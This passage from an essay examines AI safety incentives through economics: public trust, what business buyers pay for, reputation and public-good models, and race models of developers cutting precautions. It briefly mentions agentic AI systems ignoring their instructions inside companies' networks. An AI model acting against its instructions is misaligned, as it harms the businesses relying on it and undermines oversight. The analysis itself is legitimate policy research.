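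Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026) calls trust "a deployment constraint" because a data centre needs public permission. Veleonis, a consultancy that advises companies on public opinion, surveyed 1,566 registered voters in May 2026 and found that 33% would oppose a nearby data centre regardless of the details. Companies might still persuade many of the others, and a poll can't measure how many projects local governments will block.

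Safer AI also may not do much to persuade these opponents. When Quinnipiac gave them three possible reasons for their opposition, 72% chose electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. A developer would probably win more of them over by paying for a power plant than by testing its models for another three months. Quinnipiac didn't offer fear of AI as an option, so some people may also object to the technology itself. But half the voters in the Veleonis survey also named electricity, water or other environmental concerns.

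A reputation for safety doesn't seem to earn a company much public trust either. Veleonis asked voters which of eight companies they trusted most to develop AI responsibly, and 59% chose none of them or were unsure. Google came first with 10%. Amodei has warned about AI's dangers more than most executives, yet voters with a negative view of him outnumbered those with a positive one by 33 points. The gap was 51 points for OpenAI's Sam Altman and only 3 points for Microsoft's Satya Nadella. In the survey of young Americans, 75% didn't trust Amodei to act responsibly on AI, and 65% didn't trust Nadella to. Familiar products may improve a company's image more than safety work does.

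Distrust might also lead legislators to restrict AI companies. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. But Olson (2026) argues in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that distrust of the companies makes quick action less likely. When four leading developers endorsed a possible pause in September 2026, critics suspected them of trying to preserve their lead. White House adviser David Sacks had repeatedly dismissed calls for oversight as an attempt at regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Many critics also distrust the outside organisations that might check the developers' work, because those organisations have close ties to the developers.

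Olson mostly describes distrust among investors, officials and rival businesses, which may work differently from distrust among voters. In the Veleonis survey, 58% of respondents favoured more federal regulation, but 83% distrusted Congress to regulate AI responsibly. Veleonis expects this to shift the pressure to the states, which decide where data centres can go, what incentives they receive and who pays for their electricity.

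## Which kinds of safety buyers pay for

Businesses that buy AI have more practical reasons to care about safety than most voters do. If a bank's chatbot leaks account details or invents a refund policy, the bank has to deal with angry customers. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, said in a Stanford interview (McDowell, 2026) that most of the company's revenue comes from businesses, which are risk-averse and don't want unpredictable models. The Stanford Daily's *Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei urges students to combine innovation with responsibility* (2026) quotes her as saying, "It's actually really good for business to be safe."

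Her brother Dario told investors much the same shortly before the company's stock market debut. According to Gomez in *Anthropic CEO sells investors on safety, 'no jerks' culture*, he said Anthropic chose to focus on businesses because this was "synergistic" with safety. Part of his reasoning, he told Kahn, is that companies that serve consumers tend to make money from their attention, which is a reason to make products addictive, whereas a business customer wants the model to do its job.

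Some customers seem to agree. Nick Johnston, who runs technology partnerships at the software company Salesforce, told Kahn that its clients, especially in finance and health care, had pushed it towards Anthropic because they thought Claude was more secure. Independent safety benchmarks support their impression. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated that Anthropic had about a third of the business market in 2025, compared with 25% for OpenAI, but OpenAI disputes the figures.

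It is hard to tell how much of this success is due to safety. Kahn attributes it largely to Claude's performance, especially at coding. The design company Figma chose Claude for the quality of its code, and Microsoft chose it because it handled spreadsheets and presentations better. The drug maker Novo Nordisk used it to cut the time needed to compile a clinical trial report from at least 12 weeks to about 10 minutes. Claude also costs considerably more than its rivals, but customers may be paying extra for better code rather than safety. Isolating the effect of safety would require comparing two equally capable models that differed only in safety.

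The Amodeis also have an obvious interest in saying that safety sells, though they don't always say so. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI* that Dario Amodei admitted the company struggles to balance safety with profits.

### When a reputation is worth keeping

Suppose a developer has convinced its customers that its model is safe. It could now save money by testing less, and customers wouldn't notice until something went wrong. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) argued that the prospect of losing profit on future sales could stop a firm from doing this, even if no court enforced its promises and its managers didn't value honesty for its own sake.

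Let G be the one-time gain from cutting quality, π the yearly profit from maintaining it, and r the yearly interest rate. A profit of π every year from next year onwards is worth π/r today, so the firm keeps its promise if

π/r > G

At an interest rate of 10%, a firm that earns 5 a year indefinitely has future earnings worth 50 today. If it would lose those earnings by cheating, it will cheat only when doing so saves more than 50.

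Klein and Leffler assume that customers tell each other everything, so a firm that cheats one of them loses them all. Even this isn't enough to keep the firm honest if competition has pushed its price down to its costs, because it then has no future profit to lose. Customers therefore have to pay a premium for quality. The firm can also reassure them by investing in things that would be worthless without their business, such as a brand. Klein and Leffler therefore think heavy advertising can be a sign of quality. An AI developer's data centre contract would be less reassuring, since other developers are short of computing power and would probably take it over.

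The leading AI companies seem to have a lot to lose from a safety failure. Observer's *Anthropic’s Daniela Amodei Charts Leaner A.I. Strategy* (2026) put Anthropic's value at $965 billion in June 2026, but Kahn cites forecasts that it would break even only in 2028. Most of that value must therefore come from the future profits investors expect. If a safety failure permanently drove away its business customers, Anthropic would lose far more than it could save by skimping on tests.

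This threat works only if buyers eventually find out about the quality, they are repeat customers, and the firm expects to be around to serve them. Businesses use AI every day and can cancel, but a company that has built its software around one model may find switching expensive.

It is less certain that a developer expects to still be competing in future years. Suppose the firm that earns 5 a year thinks it has a 50% chance each year of going bankrupt or falling hopelessly behind. Its future profits are then worth only about 4 today instead of 50, so it would cheat for a small saving.

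The threat is also weaker for a developer with customers waiting, and Anthropic seems to want a short queue. Observer quotes Daniela Amodei as preferring "a little bit more demand for the product than we're able to serve". She was worried about buying computing power that the company couldn't pay for.

The rewards for good behaviour also depend on capacity. In Rogerson's *Reputation and Product Quality* (1983), high-quality firms get more customers because fewer leave dissatisfied and word of mouth brings in others. A developer already at capacity can't serve extra customers, so its reward has to come from a price premium, as in Klein and Leffler's model.

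### Safety that buyers cannot see

George Akerlof's 1970 paper on the market for used cars describes what can happen when buyers can't tell good products from bad ones. Suppose a safe AI model costs 9 to supply and is worth 10 to a customer, while an unsafe one costs 5 and is worth 6. If half the models on sale are safe, a customer who can't tell them apart will pay at most 8. Suppliers of safe models lose money at that price and withdraw, leaving only unsafe ones. A customer who could identify a safe model would have paid 9.50 for it.

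In practice, buyers usually learn something after the purchase. Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, studied markets in which firms can cut quality and profit until buyers catch on. His working paper, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980), gives the price that just removes the temptation:

p = c + r·(c − c₀)

Here c is the cost of the high-quality product, c₀ is the cost of the worst product the firm could get away with selling, and r is the interest rate over the time between purchases. The firm saves c − c₀ by cheating, and the premium has to make up for that. If buyers discover the true quality only with probability d after each purchase, r becomes r/d. Shapiro mentions safety features as an example of a quality that is hard to judge even after buying the product.

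Suppose a careful developer's costs are 8 per unit, a careless one's are 5, and r is 5%. If customers always notice the difference, a price of 8.15 is enough to keep the developer careful. If they notice one time in ten, the price has to be 9.50, and at one time in a hundred, it has to be 23. Few customers would pay nearly three times the careful developer's cost for safety they almost never see. Concern for reputation can therefore keep a developer careful about mistakes its model makes every week much more easily than about a rare danger.

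Better information reduces the premium. A legal minimum standard does too, because it limits how much a firm can save by cheating. If the worst legal product cost 7 instead of 5, the premium in the last case would fall from 15 to 5. However, Shapiro points out that the standard also removes cheaper products that some buyers would have preferred.

A developer can try to signal safety that customers can't check for themselves. Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties its precautions to the dangers of each model, and issued public warnings about AI. Fortune (2026) argues that this won over engineers, safety researchers, business buyers and investors, but also claims that airlines found that talking about their own dangers made people more afraid. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, calls Anthropic's signal a "veneer of safety" used for marketing. Customers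 notice ordinary chatbot errors most, but she thinks the company paid too little attention to them and too much to future catastrophes.

Firms also have less reason to be careful when they share a reputation. Klein and Leffler note that if buyers can't tell which firm made a bad product, the whole industry loses sales. Suppose a scandal would cost ten equally large AI companies 100 in total. The company at fault would lose only 10, so it wouldn't pay 20 to prevent the scandal. Jean Tirole's 1996 theory of collective reputations explains how a group can keep a bad name long after the people who earned it have left. Newcomers inherit the distrust and may not bother to behave well, since they would gain little from it. Users moved from ChatGPT to Claude after OpenAI's Pentagon deal, which suggests that AI companies have some reputation of their own, though perhaps more for their politics than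 for how well they prevent rare dangers.

### When the buyer is another company

Even if buyers could see exactly how safe a model was, its developer might still invest too little, as in Tsoy's account of a developer and its competing clients. It has four steps:

1. The developer decides how much to invest in making its AI safer.
2. Each client bargains with the developer over the fee for using it.
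3. Each client decides how much safety training to add with its own data.
4. The clients compete for customers by choosing how much to sell.

More safety training makes accidents rarer, but each extra batch of data helps less than the one before. A client's cost per unit sold, including the cost of accidents, is

c = a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β

where a is the cost with a perfectly trained model and b is the penalty for imperfect training. The client contributes k units of safety data and the developer n. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because a travel agency's own data suit its chatbot better than the developer's general data do, while β determines how quickly more data reduce the penalty.

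Each client adds data until another batch would cost more than it saves. The client therefore has a target for the combined total, and adds enough to the developer's data to reach it. If the developer provides more, the clients add less, but the total doesn't fall.

Competition raises this target because a client with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more and take customers from its rivals. The client counts those customers as a gain, but for the industry the rivals' loss partly offsets it. For example, if five clients' products score 0.5 on Tsoy's similarity scale from 0 to 1, and doubling the data halves the penalty, his formulas put each client's target about 53% above the level that maximizes joint profit. But more competition can also lower total safety, because additional clients leave each one with fewer sales over which to spread the cost of training.

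The developer has to invest before it bargains. Suppose a safety improvement would cost it 7 and save each of five clients 2, or 10 altogether. If bargaining gives the developer half of that gain, it receives 5 and doesn't make the improvement. The clients would be better off paying it 1.50 each to go ahead, but each negotiates its own fee, so nobody arranges this. The developer has a stronger incentive when it has more clients, because one improvement benefits all of them. If it has enough clients, it may invest so much that they don't need to add anything.

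Tsoy also finds that regulation can help. A minimum standard for the clients' finished products has no effect if they already meet it. If they don't, the clients invest more in safety and the developer doesn't invest less. A standard for the developer lets clients invest less, but total investment doesn't fall. A moderate standard of this kind can even raise the industry's joint profit, because it makes the developer invest in safety that the clients together would have been willing to pay for. If the rules are too strict, clients may stop using the AI or the developer may leave the market.

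Regulators could also subsidise the developer's safety work or fine companies for accidents. Fines make companies invest more in safety but lower their profits. Moving existing accident costs from the clients to the developer changes nothing, since the developer recovers them through higher fees. All of these results assume perfect enforcement, which would be difficult if the regulator couldn't measure safety either.

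These results apply only to small errors. The model assumes that accidents decline smoothly as training data increase, and that the penalty for imperfect training is small compared with the profit on each sale. Neither assumption is plausible for a catastrophe, which might also mostly harm people who aren't the clients' customers. Competing clients spend a lot on safety in the model, but we can infer very little from that about whether anyone would pay to prevent a disaster.

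### What buyers would pay for each kind of safety work

Buyers have the strongest reason to pay when they can see the safety work and would suffer without it.

| Safety work | Can buyers see it? | Who is harmed without it? | Would buyers pay for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Usually, through daily use | Buyers and their customers | Yes |
| Protection against misuse | Rarely, unless it blocks them | Mostly outsiders, sometimes buyers | Only where it also protects them |
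| Control of capable systems | Rarely, until something goes wrong | Buyers and outsiders | A little, and more after an incident |
| Delay for testing | They see the delay but not the accidents it prevents | Depends on the flaw | Usually not |

Safeguards against misuse can also hinder buyers' legitimate work. Anthropic lets verified users bypass some restrictions, but the review may take days or weeks, according to a company report that Davis quotes in *The Technical Problems of AI Safety are Solved*. A buyer who encounters these safeguards only when they interfere with its work may prefer a developer with weaker ones.

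Customers are more likely than they used to be to pay for research on controlling capable AI systems. Businesses increasingly let these systems act inside their networks, so they could be the first harmed if a system ignores its instructions. The attack on Hugging Face gave them a concrete example. But a customer can't easily tell whether a developer has solved the problem or has just been lucky so far. Shapiro (1982) also argues in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation* that sellers gain a reputation for quality only after a delay.

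Buyers' wishes and safety conflict most directly when a developer delays a release. Daniela Amodei told McDowell's audience that safety and revenue had been completely aligned until recently, but that there was now a tension over timing. Anthropic had held back its Mythos model, which customers wanted, because it could find and exploit weaknesses in software. According to Observer, Anthropic gave early access to vetted organisations in about 15 countries, including Samsung and the login-security company Okta, so that defenders would have a head start. Some customers may have benefited from the wait, since companies that run vulnerable software have good reason to want it fixed before attackers get the same tool.

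Even so, Amodei called telling customers to wait "uncomfortable", and she justified the decision by the company's mission rather than by what customers wanted. Anthropic's earlier decision to hold back its first chatbot in 2022 probably cost it billions of dollars, according to TIME.

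## Harm to outsiders and safety research as a public good

Developers may spend too little on safety because they ignore harm to people who neither sell nor buy their products, or because each hopes another developer will pay for research they can all use. These two failures call for different remedies, though people often treat them as one.

Suppose four developers could pay for a set of safety tests that costs 60. Once the tests exist, anyone can use them. They are worth 25 to each developer and 300 to everyone else, or 400 in all. A developer that paid for them alone would lose 35, so none does. If the four split the bill, each would pay 15 and come out 10 ahead. But each would do better by letting the other three pay 20 each, since those three would still come out 5 ahead and so might agree to pay. If two developers tried this, the remaining two would have to pay 30 each, more than the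 tests are worth to them, and they would refuse.

Now suppose a method for monitoring AI systems brings the same benefits but costs 150. If the four developers split the cost equally, each would pay 37.50 for something worth 25 to it. They would refuse to fund the method even if they cooperated perfectly, because three-quarters of the benefit goes to outsiders.

An industry body that collected dues from all four developers could pay for the tests. So could a single company formed by merging them, since it would receive the whole 100 that the tests are worth to developers. Neither would pay for the monitoring method without a grant. The four developers would need more than 50 to fund it together, and one developer acting alone would need more than 125. Holding developers responsible for outsiders' losses, through courts or regulators, could also get the method funded.

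### Why harm to outsiders costs developers so little

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) points out that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace. If an AI system costs a million people $5 each, the total is $5 million, but hardly anyone will spend a day complaining about $5. Harm is difficult to trace when several companies share responsibility for it, such as the developer of a model, the firm that built an application on that model and the business that used the application.

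A company can have almost no incentive to prevent harm that is delayed and hard to trace. At an interest rate of 10%, a loss of 100 in twenty years is worth about 15 today. If there is only a one-in-ten chance that anyone will connect the loss to the company, its expected cost falls to 1.5, so the company would spend no more than that on prevention. A government that discounted the future at 2% a year would spend up to 67 to prevent the same loss.

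A flaw in one model can also harm many outsiders at once, including patients who may not know which model their hospital uses. Bengio and colleagues note that a small number of models underpin applications in health care, finance and education, so a flaw in one can affect all three fields.

### How much safety research is enough

In 1954, the economist Paul Samuelson gave a general condition for the right amount of a public good. If we measure benefits in money, it is

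B₁′(X) + B₂′(X) + … + Bₙ′(X) = C′(X)

Here X is the total amount of the good, Bᵢ′ is what one more unit is worth to person i, and C′ is what that unit costs. Everyone can use the same research result, so their benefits add up, whereas a loaf of bread benefits only the person who eats it. Society should keep funding research until the combined benefit of one more unit equals its cost.

Suppose each unit of safety research costs 5. When X units already exist, one more is worth 25/X to each of the four developers and 300/X to outsiders, so each additional unit is worth less as the total grows.

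| Whose benefits count | Condition | Amount of research |
|---|---|---|
| One developer's | 25/X = 5 | 5 |
| All four developers' | 100/X = 5 | 20 |
| Everyone's | 400/X = 5 | 80 |

Ignoring harm to outsiders reduces the amount of safety research from 80 units to 20, and free-riding reduces it further to 5. Those 5 units are the total for the whole industry, because no developer wants to add more once the total reaches 5.

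In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Hal Varian shows that this total stays the same when more identical contributors join, although the amount that would be best for the group rises. With eight developers instead of four, the industry would still produce 5 units, but the eight together would want 40. If one developer has more to gain than the rest, it pays for everything. A developer that valued another unit at 50/X would fund 10 units, and the others would fund none. It would do this for its own benefit, though it might look generous.

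*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that exploratory safety research is probably in short supply because it has large upfront costs and much of the benefit goes to others. It describes public grants as essential and suggests that an insurance mandate could also require AI companies or their insurers to fund research jointly.

### Which safety work is a public good

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a 2025 paper by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, uses the two features of a public good to classify other goods as well. An oil reserve has neither feature, because its owner can keep people out and oil that one person burns is no longer available to others, so it is a private good. Fish in the ocean are a common good, since anyone can catch them but each catch leaves fewer. A satellite network is a club good, because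 it can serve many users but its owner can exclude those who don't pay.

Published safety research is non-rival and non-excludable, although the researchers and computing power that produce it are neither. Blomquist and colleagues think that even research a company tries to protect tends to spread, because the AI field has a tradition of open publication. If four developers shared a testing method only among themselves, it would become a club good. They could exclude anyone who didn't contribute, which would largely solve the free-riding problem, but other developers' systems would go untested.

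A safeguard on a company's own model is mostly not a public good for developers. A filter that runs on Claude doesn't screen what people ask ChatGPT, so OpenAI can't save money by relying on it. Anthropic may still spend too little on its filter because the company ignores harm to outsiders, but not because rivals can free-ride on the filter.

Information about misuse is useful to everyone but may hurt the company that discloses it. *AI Safety is a Market Failure*, published by the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy institute, discusses Anthropic's disclosure that attackers had used Claude in a sophisticated cyberattack. It argues that a company that discloses such an incident risks a lower valuation and closer attention from regulators, while competitors that keep quiet go unpunished.

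Calling safety a public good could even make companies invest less in it. Blomquist and colleagues worry that companies would have to share their advances but still pay to develop them. For example, a company might pay 20 to develop a method worth 25 to it as a secret, but not if sharing the method with rivals would reduce that value to 10.

### When the least careful developer decides

The analysis so far assumes that every developer's research adds to a common total. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that some public goods instead follow a "weakest-link" rule, under which the smallest contribution determines how much everyone gets. Varian gives the example of a city wall that is only as good as its lowest point. If a terrorist can choose between four AI models and one will help, the safeguards on the other three may not matter much.

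Suppose X is now the lowest level of care among the four developers. Raising X by one unit is still worth 25/X to each of them, but each pays 5 per unit for its own care. A developer that expects the others to be just as careful will choose 5 units, where 25/X = 5. If the four decided together, raising X by one unit would be worth 100/X to them and cost 20, because all four would have to increase their care. They would also choose 5 units, where 100/X = 20. None of them can free-ride, because a developer that cuts its own care reduces everyone's protection, including its own.

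This explains Hirshleifer's finding that people underprovide weakest-link goods less than ordinary public goods. But it doesn't help outsiders. If their benefits counted too, the condition would be 400/X = 20, and every developer would have to provide 20 units.

The result also changes when developers differ. Suppose a unit of care costs 2.5 for three developers and 12.5 for the fourth. Each of the three would like everyone to provide 10 units, but the fourth will provide only 2. Anything the others provide beyond 2 is wasted, so they also stop at 2, although 5 units each would be best for the group. Varian finds that a weakest-link system tends to become less reliable as more parties join, since a larger group is more likely to include one for whom care is expensive.

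This gives careful developers a selfish reason to share their research. If published methods cut the fourth developer's cost from 12.5 to 5, the common level of care would rise from 2 to 5, and each of the others would gain about 15 after paying for its own extra care. They would gain nothing from adopting stricter safeguards just to set a good example.

Developers also need to expect each other to take care. A developer that thinks another will do nothing has no reason to do anything itself, so the level of care can stay low even when all would prefer it higher. Varian shows that parties who act in turn and can see what the others have done will reach the best level that each is willing to match. However, Barbieri and Malueg, in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, find that when the parties don't know each other's costs, even the best outcome they can reach on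 their own is inefficient. AI developers probably have only a rough idea of what safeguards cost their rivals.

Free-riding is worst under what Hirshleifer calls the "best-shot" rule, where only the largest contribution matters. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that a breakthrough in formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that a system meets its specification, might be such a case. One success could serve everyone, so each developer would prefer that another pay for the attempt. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested the theory and found, as predicted, that people free-rode least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule.

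Most AI risks probably lie somewhere between these extremes. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (Cornes, 2007) studies "weaker-link" goods, where low contributions matter most but higher ones still help. Accidents may be like this. If each of four developers has an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one is about 3.9%. A developer that eliminates its own risk cuts this to 3.0%, even if the others change nothing. But if one of the others is careless and has a 20% chance, the same effort only cuts the total from 22.4% to 21.6%.

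### What society might pay

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) estimates how much it would be worth paying to make human extinction less likely. Like American government agencies, he values a life at about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the United States produces per person in a year. People would be protecting the rest of their lives, though, so they could spread the cost over many years.

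In his main case, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone in about ten years if nobody spends anything to prevent it. Spending can remove at most half of this risk. If the country spent a full year's GDP on prevention, it would remove half of the removable part. Let s be the share of GDP that it spends every year for ten years. The remaining risk is then

risk = 0.5% + 0.5% × e^(−6.93·s)

More spending on safety reduces the risk but leaves people less to consume. Jones finds that if people place no value on future generations, the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If they cared about one future generation as large as today's population, the best amount would rise to 29.5%.

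Nobody knows the true numbers, so Jones also ran 10 million simulations. He varied the risk from 0 to 2% and the share of it that spending could remove from 0 to 100%, along with the value of life, the time available and how effectively spending reduces the risk. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of the simulations, but zero in 33.1%, where the risk was too small or too hard to reduce. For example, if the risk in the main case were 0.1% instead of 1%, the best choice would be to spend nothing.

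Jones told Gilson (2026) that the right amount to spend on AI safety is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". His modelling suggests at least 1% of American GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. This is a useful benchmark, but it depends heavily on guesses about how much the spending would reduce risk. If much of the money went on higher salaries for the same few researchers, it would buy less safety than he assumes. When Jones assumes that spending a full year's GDP would remove only a fifth of the removable risk, the best share of GDP to spend falls from 15.8% to 7.2%.

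The spending benchmark is for society as a whole, and developers would not choose to spend that much themselves. Jones says that developers' actions have "huge externalities" and raises the possibility of taxing AI chips to pay for safety research.

### Why developers might do more

A developer would bear part of the loss from a catastrophe that killed everyone, because its owners, staff and customers would die too. On Jones's valuation, a 1% risk of extinction costs some 340 million Americans about $34 trillion together. At Anthropic's June 2026 valuation, a 1% chance of losing the whole company would cost its shareholders about $10 billion. That is tiny compared with the public's loss, and adding the value of the shareholders' own lives wouldn't close the gap.

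Still, a developer that believed in a 1% risk, and so an expected loss of $10 billion, should be willing to spend up to $5 billion if it could halve that risk by itself, even without counting anyone else's life. This is a serious objection to the idea that developers have no financial reason to prevent a catastrophe. But if the developer thinks the risk is only 0.01%, halving it is worth just $50 million. It also has less reason to spend if most of the risk comes from its rivals, and the pressure to stay ahead of them is a separate deterrent.

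Some critics see ignorance as the main problem. Developers who would die in a catastrophe would want to avoid it if they understood the danger, but they may misjudge the effects of their own systems. Better evidence about the risk could then do more good than a tax. That seems right for a catastrophe that would kill everyone, but much less so for a disaster that the developers would survive, such as a cyberattack on another country's hospitals.

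Developers also publish safety research voluntarily. Takshashila Institution notes that Anthropic has released work on explaining how its models reach their answers, but asks whether the company's incentives would be different if it were listed on the stock market. Harrison and Hirshleifer acknowledge that people free-ride much less in practice than traditional theory predicts. Still, the theory allows for some published research. In the earlier example, developers fund 5 units of research when society would want 80, so the existence of some published research doesn't show that there is enough.

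Finally, some safety research makes models more useful. If the monitoring method that costs 150 also raised each developer's profit by 15, it would be worth 160 to the four of them, and they would pay for it together. The higher fees in Tsoy's model have a similar effect. But if all four developers improved their products in the same way, competition might pass much of the gain on to customers and leave the developers unwilling to pay.

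This incentive favours work closely tied to capability. Blomquist and colleagues include reliability and some research on making systems follow human intentions in this category. Incident response plans, documentation standards and shutdown mechanisms are easier to separate from capability, so companies have less commercial reason to pay for them. Research that improves capability may also create new dangers. For example, understanding better how models work could help people supervise them, but it could also help a company build riskier ones.

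## How the race to lead lowers spending on safety

A developer whose system might kill its own owners and staff has a reason to be careful even if it cares about nobody else. Competition weakens that reason, because a firm that slows down may lose the lead, while its rivals share the benefit of its care and their systems stay as dangerous as before. Researchers have modelled this kind of race in several ways, and the main models leave out public trust. The firms compete to lead a future market, which they want to do whether or not people trust them today.

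### Two teams and one prize

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. If it works, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. A disaster leaves every team with 0, so when e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

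If two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1 both choose a safety level of 0.8, without knowing how capable either of them is, each has a 50% chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by one percentage point, and winning is worth 0.8, so it gains 0.008. The cut also makes its own system riskier, but that matters only in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, so it loses only 0.005. Both teams therefore keep cutting until they reach 0.5, where the gain equals the loss and the chance of disaster is 50%. Each team's expected payoff is then 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both had taken full precautions.

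In general, teams that know nothing about capabilities choose

s = µ/(e·n)

or full safety if this comes to more than 1. Extra teams make the race more dangerous because each one is less likely to win, and so has less reason to worry about what its own system would do. With five teams instead of two, the chance of disaster is 80%.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information makes things worse too. If everyone's capability is public, the best team only has to stay ahead of the second best. At e = 1 it sets its safety equal to the gap between them, because a rival with no precautions at all could then only draw level. If the two capabilities are 0.9 and 0.8, the winner's safety level is 0.1. If each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams gamble most. With µ = 1, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

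| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Extra teams usually raise the risk, but they can lower it if each team knows only its own capability and skipping precautions gains little speed, because a larger field is then less likely to have a weak, reckless winner. With µ = 4 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk slightly, from 4.7% to 4.0%.

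The model is very simple. Each team makes a single choice and can't react to the others, and there is only one prize. But it explains how teams that all dread a disaster could still make one likely.

### Racing for a prize that isn't worth having

In Armstrong's model, a disaster is never worse than losing to a bitter enemy. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, consider a disaster so bad that the prize, artificial general intelligence (AGI), has a negative expected value. AGI is a system that performs a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people do. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed, which makes them more likely to build AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows them down. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes into speed, so AGI arrives sooner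 and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

In the model, a firm that achieves AGI can expect to gain only if the market is below a critical size. In larger markets, firms cut safety so far that achieving AGI has negative expected value, but they race anyway. Dziuda explained in an account by UChicago Harris (2026), her university's school of public policy, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

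Suppose, for illustration, that AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it safely, and that every firm loses 200 in a catastrophe, whoever causes it. If the chance of catastrophe is 40%, the winner's expected payoff is 60 − 80 = −20. A firm that stays out still faces the 40% risk from the others, so its expected payoff is −80. If it joins and has a one-in-five chance of winning, it expects to gain 12 and lose the same 80, for a total of −68. The firm expects a loss either way, but a smaller one if it joins. It would join even if its entry raised the risk of catastrophe to 45%, because its expected payoff would then be −79.

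This could also explain why some AI executives warn of disaster and ask for regulation while spending billions on the technology. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that firms may support common rules because these reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. A less charitable explanation is that they want to shut out smaller competitors, and both could be true of the same company.

Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but the effect on risk reverses when the market reaches the critical size. UChicago Harris reports that in markets with few firms, extra resources may improve safety because developers can do more safety work alongside capability work. Limiting computing power in such a market could therefore increase risk.

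The model may fit AI poorly, partly because it assumes a fixed pool of resources. A new AI company usually brings in money from new investors rather than only dividing what the industry already had. The model also assumes that being first is enormously valuable, which not everyone accepts.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies similar reasoning to the United States and China. It treats safety work as an "alignment tax" that slows development by using computing power and time, and argues that each side undervalues waiting because it is so afraid of coming second. As evidence, it cites AI companies that closed their safety teams. This evidence is weak, because a company might close a team after a quarrel, or move its members elsewhere, for reasons unrelated to China.

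### When fear of disaster slows the race

If a disaster would end a firm's profits for good, the firm might slow down out of self-interest. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) work out when two firms would do so without government intervention. Each firm can change how fast it develops its capability at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, such as the state of research on controlling AI, rises steadily at less than full speed. There is no danger as long as neither firm's capability is above the threshold, but once one firm passes it, both are exposed to a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks with its rival's.

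The result depends on the hazard, the yearly rate of disaster. Suppose a firm's own progress at full speed adds 20% a year to its profit, its rival's progress subtracts 10%, and the safety threshold rises at half of full speed. For simplicity, assume the hazard is constant whenever a firm is above the threshold.

If both firms race, each one's profit grows by 10% a year. If both stay level with the threshold, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, it grows by 5%. Racing together therefore adds 5 percentage points of growth. When the hazard is below 5%, both firms prefer racing together and do so, however much the public might want them to slow down.

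If a firm's rival is certain to race, the firm loses 10% to the rival's progress whatever it does. Slowing to the pace of safety would cut its own growth from 20% to 10%, so it keeps racing unless the hazard is above 10%. Above that level, it does better to slow down for a while even if its rival never will, so the equilibrium shifts from all-out racing to pacing.

Between 5% and 10%, the firms may either race or pace. Both would rather pace, but a firm can't make that happen just by slowing down, because its rival may not follow. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm with a small lead over a rival determined to race earns 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit by racing, and 0.3396 by slowing until the rival catches up and then racing. That difference of about 1.5% is enough to make the firm race.

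Pacing is easier to sustain when safety progresses faster, the hazard is higher and firms are more patient. But even a high hazard doesn't guarantee safety. If capabilities are already far above the threshold, the leader may keep racing because it would lose too much by waiting. This suggests that the firms need to start pacing early.

Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain in the model. Companies use new systems internally before they release them, so a firm might speed up for some time before its rival notices. By then it has a lead that the rival can't take away. With the growth rates above and an interest rate of 15%, firms can sustain pacing at a hazard of 6% only if they can hide their progress for less than about two years. At a hazard of 5.2%, the limit is about five months. Above 10%, they can sustain pacing however long the delay before a rival notices. Fudenberg and Koh suggest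 that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten this delay.

This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information makes a race more dangerous. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose once and can't respond to each other, so all they learn from information is when the contest is close. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond when a rival speeds up, and the prospect of that response deters rivals from speeding up.

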